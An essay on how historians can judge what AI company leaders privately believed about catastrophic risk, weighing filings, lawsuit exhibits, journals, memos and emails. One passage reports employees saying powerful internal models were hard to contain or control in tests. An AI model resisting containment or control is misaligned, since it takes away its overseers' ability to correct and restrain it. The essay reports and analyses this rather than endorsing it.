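Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement signed by its chief executive, and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in such a statement does not become a false statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission made the statement misleading. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a company believed what it said, which is unusually close to the historian's question.

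Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI progress. The company can meet it by observing such a speed-up or by expecting one. In its amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic (November 2026) announced that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

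That is a statement of belief about the future, and a false one could have led to a lawsuit. US law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. It is therefore reasonable to think that people at Anthropic did expect much faster progress. But the company was also offering shares at the time, and investors in an AI company hope for rapid progress. An insider who privately expected progress to slow down would have been tempted to write the same thing, despite the legal risk.

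The filing is weaker evidence of how dangerous anyone at Anthropic thought this progress would be. Somebody can expect AI to improve twice as fast and think the extra speed will mostly help to cure diseases. Crossing a threshold in a safety policy shows that the company had agreed in advance to treat such a speed-up as a reason for care. Lawyers, bankers and directors, as well as the chief executive, shape what a company states as "we" in a filing. Amodei's signature makes him answerable for the sentence, but he may have been more or less confident than it sounds.

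A risk factor listed in a company's filing shows that somebody thought of the danger, but almost nothing about how likely they thought it was. A company that has warned investors about a hazard is harder to sue when it happens, so its lawyers include every hazard they can think of. An entry about catastrophic misuse of AI might appear beside one about losing office space.

### Private remarks at second hand

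People who know AI executives often report what the executives say in private. Such reports are hearsay, so a historian first needs to find out who originally told the story.

In a well-known example, Google co-founder Larry Page supposedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds, during a party in California's Napa Valley. Musk has told the story many times, and most retellings go back to him. He is Page's rival and uses the story to explain why the world needed OpenAI. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, also described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), so there are at least two witnesses. Tegmark is friendly with Musk and the two may have discussed it since, which makes his account less independent.

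Accounts disagree on when the argument happened. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, while *Ego, Fear and Money* (New York Times, 2023) places it at his 2015 party. The date matters because Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the argument could help explain why Musk tried to stop the purchase only if it happened before then.

Even an exact record of the quarrel would provide little evidence of what Page privately believed about the risk. Calling someone a speciesist expresses a view on whether it would be bad for machines to replace people, and Page could have said it while thinking that they never would.

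Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on Steven Bartlett's podcast in December 2025 that the head of a leading AI company had told him privately that governments would regulate AI only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell heard the remark himself and reported it under his own name. But he has campaigned for regulation for years, and may have remembered the conversation in the form that best supports his case. Because he didn't name the executive, nobody can compare the remark with what that person says in public. The remark is about how governments behave and doesn't include an estimate of how likely the disaster is, so anyone who retells it as "AI bosses expect a Chernobyl" has added that claim.

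### Fear among employees

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

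This report is evidence about staff, and "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones do. The belief that a model is unsafe to release is much weaker than the belief that it will cause a catastrophe. Still, these people work with the models and spoke before anyone knew how things would turn out, so a historian will want to keep the report as evidence.

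The staff's warnings are much weaker evidence of what Altman and Amodei believed. As with the surveyor's memo to Calder, a historian would have to show that the warnings reached them and that they agreed. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. So by 24 November people who spoke for each company knew of the fears and did not dismiss them. Evidence that the chief executives shared those fears would have to come from something they wrote or decided at the time, such as a message to the staff who had complained or an order to stop a training run.

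## What the documents on AI executives show

Historians can already read some of what AI executives wrote to one another and to themselves, mostly because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Lawyers, journalists and OpenAI have published founders' emails, parts of a private journal and sworn testimony about a secret memo. Most of this material dates from the time of the events, and it wasn't written for voters or investors. On a first reading, it seems to contain a lot about money and trust but very little about how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was.

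### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the judge to undo the change, remove both men from their posts and send any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. He was claiming more than $130 billion. Donors usually can't sue a charity for changing course, so Musk tried to show that the founders had lied to him while he was still giving. His lawyers therefore had to look for evidence of private beliefs, as a historian would, but they were interested in whether the founders expected OpenAI to remain a charity, not in what they believed about risk.

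The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted Stuart Russell, an expert witness, to tell the jury that AI might cause human extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow it. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

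On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, its verdict doesn't establish whether the founders deceived him.

The lawsuit strongly affected which documents the public can see. Musk and OpenAI each published documents that helped their own side, so each could expose what the other had left out about the charity. Neither had the same reason to look for estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Molo would probably have liked to show the jury such estimates, since breaking a promise looks worse if the people who broke it thought they were handling something deadly. But after the judge's ruling, he had little use for them.

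### Brockman's journal

Brockman began his journal in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, and wrote it for himself, so it is closer to an ordinary diary than to a file kept against a colleague, although he wrote the best-known entries during a quarrel with Musk. Musk's lawyers obtained the journal in discovery, and it was still under seal when Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, reproduces her remark that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive".

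The most quoted passage is from 6 November 2017. Musk wanted Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they were running a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, he went on, "then it was a lie". Between those two sentences he had written "don't wanna say that we're committed", which Roytburg's article replaces with an ellipsis. In the full passage Brockman seems to be working out what he can honestly promise, and the omission makes it easier to mistake for a confession.

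Other lines are harder to explain away. In the same entry Brockman predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking, as ExxonMobil had accused its critics, and prints longer extracts. It argues that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never lied to him. But in September Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with the company, had told him that both men said they would like to continue with the nonprofit. OpenAI also chose which extracts to print, though it included some embarrassing lines, such as "the true answer is that we want him out".

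As with Riezler's diary, it can be hard to tell whose words the journal records, because Brockman noted down what other people said without quotation marks. For example, "i've worked hard on gates" is Musk talking about his attempts to get money from Bill Gates. OpenAI marked Musk's remarks in colour, but someone reading only the plain text might attribute some of them to Brockman.

The published entries contain no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but they include a good deal about money. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to The New Yorker, he also wrote that he would be happy not to get rich from OpenAI as long as nobody else did.

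One entry bears on what Musk believed. Zilis had told Brockman that Musk wouldn't risk his fortune on OpenAI or give up going to Mars. Brockman's notes continue, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first", and would change everything, "then why not?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) Whoever asked this was inferring Musk's belief from his conduct, and the inference is weak. Musk could have expected AGI to come first and still cared more about Mars, and he had already given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars.

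The nearest thing to a statement about catastrophe is in notes of a call with Musk that September, which OpenAI published alongside the journal. Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". Musk agreed and asked what they should call the company. "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. Nobody in the published notes asks what Sutskever means, so the phrase was probably familiar to everyone on the call. But he was proposing words for a mission statement and didn't say how likely he thought such a catastrophe was.

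The journal has nothing about OpenAI after 2023, so it can't show what Brockman thinks of the far more powerful models the company has built since. Musk sued in 2024, and Brockman may have stopped writing about work because he expected opposing lawyers to read his journal, or for some other reason.

### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent three of OpenAI's directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and that November they fired Altman. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's suit, that directors had asked him for the memo and that the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo. He said he sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He also said he didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

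The memo is a case against a colleague, much like the surveyor's file on Ruth Calder. On the first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, which he had been considering for at least a year. The memo may be accurate about particular messages, but it can't show how often Altman told the truth, because nobody had asked Sutskever to record that.

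It also rests largely on one person. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She was also his source for the claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out, and she was repeating what a third executive had told her. Sutskever didn't check with that executive. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to other people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. Counting each accusation as a separate source would therefore be the same error as counting every retelling of Kennedy's odds.

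The memo's most direct evidence about safety involves the model GPT-4 Turbo. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever wrote that Altman had told Murati, citing the general counsel, Jason Kwon, that the model didn't need approval from the company's safety board. When Murati asked Kwon, he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. At the deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He added that at the time he had thought he knew.

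That answer separates belief from knowledge unusually clearly. The memo remains good evidence that Sutskever believed in 2023 that Altman was lying to colleagues, a view he confirmed under oath, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman did lie. Sutskever also had reasons to soften his criticism by 2025. His financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

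His clearest statement about danger in the published passages is that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He was comparing two ways of running a company and gave no odds. The New Yorker reports that he once considered catastrophic risks legitimate but remote, and became more worried as he came to think AGI was close. A former employee recalled him telling a staff meeting that nearly everyone there would have to work on safety within a few years. This is some of the best evidence that one of these people changed his mind about the risk, but it is retrospective testimony and the employee is anonymous.

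According to Sutskever's testimony, executives told the directors in the days after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". He then supported Altman's return. So he apparently didn't think OpenAI under Altman was dangerous enough to justify destroying it. But he may have thought the danger was large and that closing one company would hardly reduce it, because others would carry on.

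### Amodei's notes

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020, took notes for years on how Altman and Brockman behaved. He headed them "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked them as private, but colleagues passed them around Silicon Valley in a collection of more than 200 pages that also included emails and memos. The New Yorker described the notes in April 2026, along with Sutskever's memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's verdict that the documents amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

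These notes resemble a file kept against colleagues more than Brockman's journal does. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," Amodei wrote. At least some of the notes also appear to have been written after the events, since he used the past tense to describe the OpenAI of 2018 as "a rotating set of schemes to raise money". If he wrote that line after leaving to found a competitor, it shows how he came to explain his departure. A historian would need the date of each note before using it as evidence of what he thought in 2018.

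Amodei's notes and Brockman's journal can be compared on one point. Amodei wrote that he asked Brockman what he wanted and that Brockman answered "money and power," which Brockman disputes. Brockman's journal supports Amodei's account about money, though it also contains the remark about being happy not to get rich. The two men wrote separately and for different purposes, so their partial agreement is stronger evidence than two accusations from Murati.

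Amodei's conduct in 2019 is decent evidence that he feared an AI race before he had a company of his own. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. When the company negotiated a large investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping that promise at the top. He then found that the contract let Microsoft block a merger, and The New Yorker reports that he confronted Altman, who doesn't remember it. Someone who thought an AI race was harmless would have had little reason to make this promise his top demand.

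But the clause would also have appealed to someone who mainly distrusted Altman, and the published quotations include no odds. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent dates from 2023, and these notes don't show whether he would have given the same range in 2019.

### The founders' emails

OpenAI posted some of the founders' emails in 2024 to defend itself, and others became court exhibits. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date. The earliest is from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015, three months after the first of Altman's blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. He wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", that the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

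People don't usually wonder whether they can stop a technology they think is harmless, so the email supports the view that Altman meant what he had written in public. But he was proposing a project to a rich man who was known to fear AI, so the email is better evidence of how he justified the project than of what he believed. "Almost definitely not" is close to a probability, but it concerns whether anyone could prevent AI. Someone who believes AI almost certainly can't be prevented can think it very dangerous and still decide to build it.

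The plans that followed assumed that AI could be dangerous. Altman wrote in June that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested that he and Musk start a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he proposed requiring the directors' approval to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". These proposals show that Altman was willing to prepare for danger, but not how likely he thought it was.

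Musk came closer to stating a belief. When he explained to Altman that November why he would take time from SpaceX and Tesla, he said that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". The remark gives some support to his testimony in 2026 that he had helped found OpenAI because AI might "kill everyone". But "potentially the biggest", like "greatest threat" in Altman's blog post, ranks the threat without giving its probability.

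In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led the rival company DeepMind, complained in an email to Musk about OpenAI's enthusiasm for giving its research away, calling the approach "actually very dangerous". The sender's name is blacked out in the email archive but appears in the exhibit that The Verge describes. Hassabis had a commercial reason to object, since free research from OpenAI could help other companies catch up with DeepMind. Even so, the email is a rare private statement about danger from someone whose papers remain closed.

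Sutskever replied to his colleagues that the article Hassabis had sent was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast. He argued that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, though sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Both men had evidently understood an argument for catastrophe, but Sutskever put it as a conditional and neither said how likely the condition was. They didn't entirely hide their plan. In March Brockman acknowledged in a draft answer for Wired magazine that OpenAI might hold back "a potentially dangerous technology".

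By 2017 the danger the founders discussed most was that one person might control AGI. That September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, for himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator. He also admitted that, because expecting success had seemed so arrogant, "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". The admission is probably sincere, since it was embarrassing to make to two partners in the middle of a negotiation. It suggests that two of the people building the technology did not yet have a settled view of at least some of its consequences.

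Brockman wrote the record's best-known line about disaster on 31 January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." It comes from a long email replying to Musk, who had just called OpenAI's failure certain. OpenAI (2024) published most of the email. The line is part of a list of ways to keep the "moral high ground", which Brockman calls "our biggest tool". He then says OpenAI needs to "communicate" that it won't destroy the world in a race. So he was partly discussing the company's reputation, with a donor who cared about safety.

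The sentence is also true whatever the odds are. Earlier in the email is a more revealing line, where Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course "to solving safety (at least in broad strokes) in the next three years". If he meant that, he believed early in 2018 that the danger was real but that researchers could largely remove it by 2021. But he was trying to keep a donor, so he had a reason to sound confident.

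Zilis came closest to giving odds of disaster. In a text message to Musk in February 2018, she wrote of "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She gave an event, a condition and a rough likelihood, which is more than any of the founders wrote. But a future that isn't good need not be a catastrophe, and she was urging Musk to act against a competitor. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down and suggested they talk by phone.

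Private messages about danger can also be recruiting tools. According to The New Yorker, Altman emailed a doctoral student at Berkeley in late 2022 that he was increasingly worried about AI that doesn't share human goals, and was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the problem. The student joined OpenAI. The company later promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the problem. Four people who worked on or with the team said it got 1 or 2 percent, a figure OpenAI disputes. If they are right, Altman may have been less worried than he sounded, or worried but convinced that falling behind competitors was worse.

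### Percentages for rivals but not for catastrophe

The founders were willing to use percentages. In February 2016 Musk thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%." Between those dates, Altman sent him a draft charter under which OpenAI might stop competing with a project that had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. All these odds are about who would succeed, not what would happen afterwards.

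Even those numbers may not be what Musk believed. In the same email as the DeepMind estimate, he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He may therefore have given a higher figure than he believed because he thought OpenAI should plan around it.

The exhibits also fit the first impression. The Verge had listed just over 80 by 1 May. Judging by its summaries, about half are mainly about donations, rent, tax returns, shares or investments. On a generous count, about fifteen mention safety or danger, and none gives a percentage chance of catastrophe.

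But this count mostly reflects what the lawsuit was about. Suppose a historian starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the founders sent each other written estimates of the odds of catastrophe. Suppose also that, if they did, there was only a one in five chance that lawyers fighting over a charity would make those messages public. Finding none would then lower the historian's estimate only to about 44 percent. The founders may also have written little about the danger because they agreed on it. People argue more about what they disagree on, and in 2017 the founders disagreed about control and shares.

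A comparison with older records suggests another reason not to make too much of the missing odds.

| Record | Type | Years covered | Who released it | Evidence about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco archive | Internal documents | 1950s onwards | A leaker, then companies under settlements and court orders | Research on addiction, hard to tie to one executive's belief |
| Riezler's diary | Diary, probably rewritten | July 1914 | His family, through an editor | World war was possible; no odds |
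| Kennedy's tapes | Secret recordings | October 1962 | Kennedy Library | Long arguments, hardly any odds |
| Challenger records | Documents and testimony | 1977–1986 | Presidential commission | One in 100 to one in 100,000, mostly collected afterwards |
| Lehman's forecast | Analysts' report | 2005 | The bank | 5 percent for a "meltdown" |
| Founders' emails | Emails and texts | Mainly 2015–2018 | OpenAI and the court | Danger in words; percentages only for competitors |
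| Brockman's journal | Diary | Published entries from 2017 | The court and OpenAI | No odds; much on money and Musk |
| Sutskever's memo | File written for directors | 2023 | Lawyers and The New Yorker | Complaints about safety reviews; no odds |
| Amodei's notes | Private notes, partly retrospective | Until 2020 or later | Colleagues and The New Yorker | Broken safety promises; no odds |

Riezler and Kennedy's advisers didn't record odds of a world war either, though they discussed little else. Only Lehman's analysts, whose job was to forecast, wrote down clear odds before the event. People rarely put percentages in diaries or in messages to friends. If AI executives have recorded odds of a catastrophe, those odds are more likely to be in an internal risk assessment than in a journal.

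### What may never come out

These documents also mostly concern one company, at a time when its models were far weaker than today's. As with tobacco, the evidence is richest for a company that was sued. Outsiders have seen very little of what Hassabis and his colleagues at Google write to one another, or of what Amodei has written privately since he founded Anthropic.

Sutskever sent his memo so that it would disappear, and it survives because somebody kept a copy. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers learned at the deposition that Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of that one but hadn't handed it over. His lawyers replied that nobody had asked for it. They also told him not to answer some questions because the answers might reveal privileged conversations. If an executive has ever asked a lawyer who would be liable for a catastrophe, that conversation is probably privileged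 too.

Executives also keep things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Earlier that year Zilis had passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop, without their phones, to talk away from Hassabis. She had heard it from Altman and another friend, so this is hearsay, partly from a rival. If it is true, some frank conversations at DeepMind probably left no record.

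According to The New Yorker, the inquiry that followed Altman's return in 2023 produced no written report. The law firm WilmerHale briefed two directors orally, partly because their personal lawyers had advised against putting the findings in writing. Bret Taylor, one of the two, said there had been no need for a formal report. Written records can also be wrong. According to notes made at the time, the director Holden Karnofsky voted against creating OpenAI's for-profit company, but the official minutes record that he abstained. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

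Confidentiality agreements can also keep witnesses quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. A historian therefore cannot assume that employees who left quietly before then were content.

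OpenAI redacted some passages in the emails it published. In one email, Musk laments that humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is redacted, and the court exhibit later showed the name was Hassabis. That redaction hid little of importance, but another covers several lines just before Brockman's list about the moral high ground. Those lines might name a chip supplier or describe a fear.

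### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

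The dispute is poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think about danger. A company might fire people for leaking whether it considered its models safe or feared what outsiders would learn. To choose between the two accounts, a historian would need the messages to METR, the rules in force when the researchers sent them, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar conduct by people who weren't raising concerns.

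The dismissals may still change what future historians can find. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who share that fear will put fewer worries in writing, whichever side is right about why OpenAI acted. A historian who finds fewer alarmed messages after October 2026 shouldn't conclude that staff had become less alarmed.

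### Lawsuits and laws that may open more records

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). This case is much closer to the trial that Gonzalez Rogers said might happen one day. If it reaches discovery, lawyers will have a reason to request risk assessments, and what executives wrote about them, from five companies instead of one.

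The companies can ask a judge to dismiss the suit before they hand over any documents. The plaintiffs are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, which generally don't require them to prove intent, so the companies could argue that their executives' private opinions are irrelevant. Even if the plaintiffs obtain the documents, a judge may keep them confidential. They could insist on publication in a settlement, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies, but they would probably need to be winning first.

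Whistleblower laws work more slowly and may not help the public directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't offer the same protection if they take the evidence to a newspaper.

The same law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These could be the best contemporaneous sources yet on what the companies think might go wrong, though executives will know that officials will read them. The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act, so for now historians can't get them through a records request.
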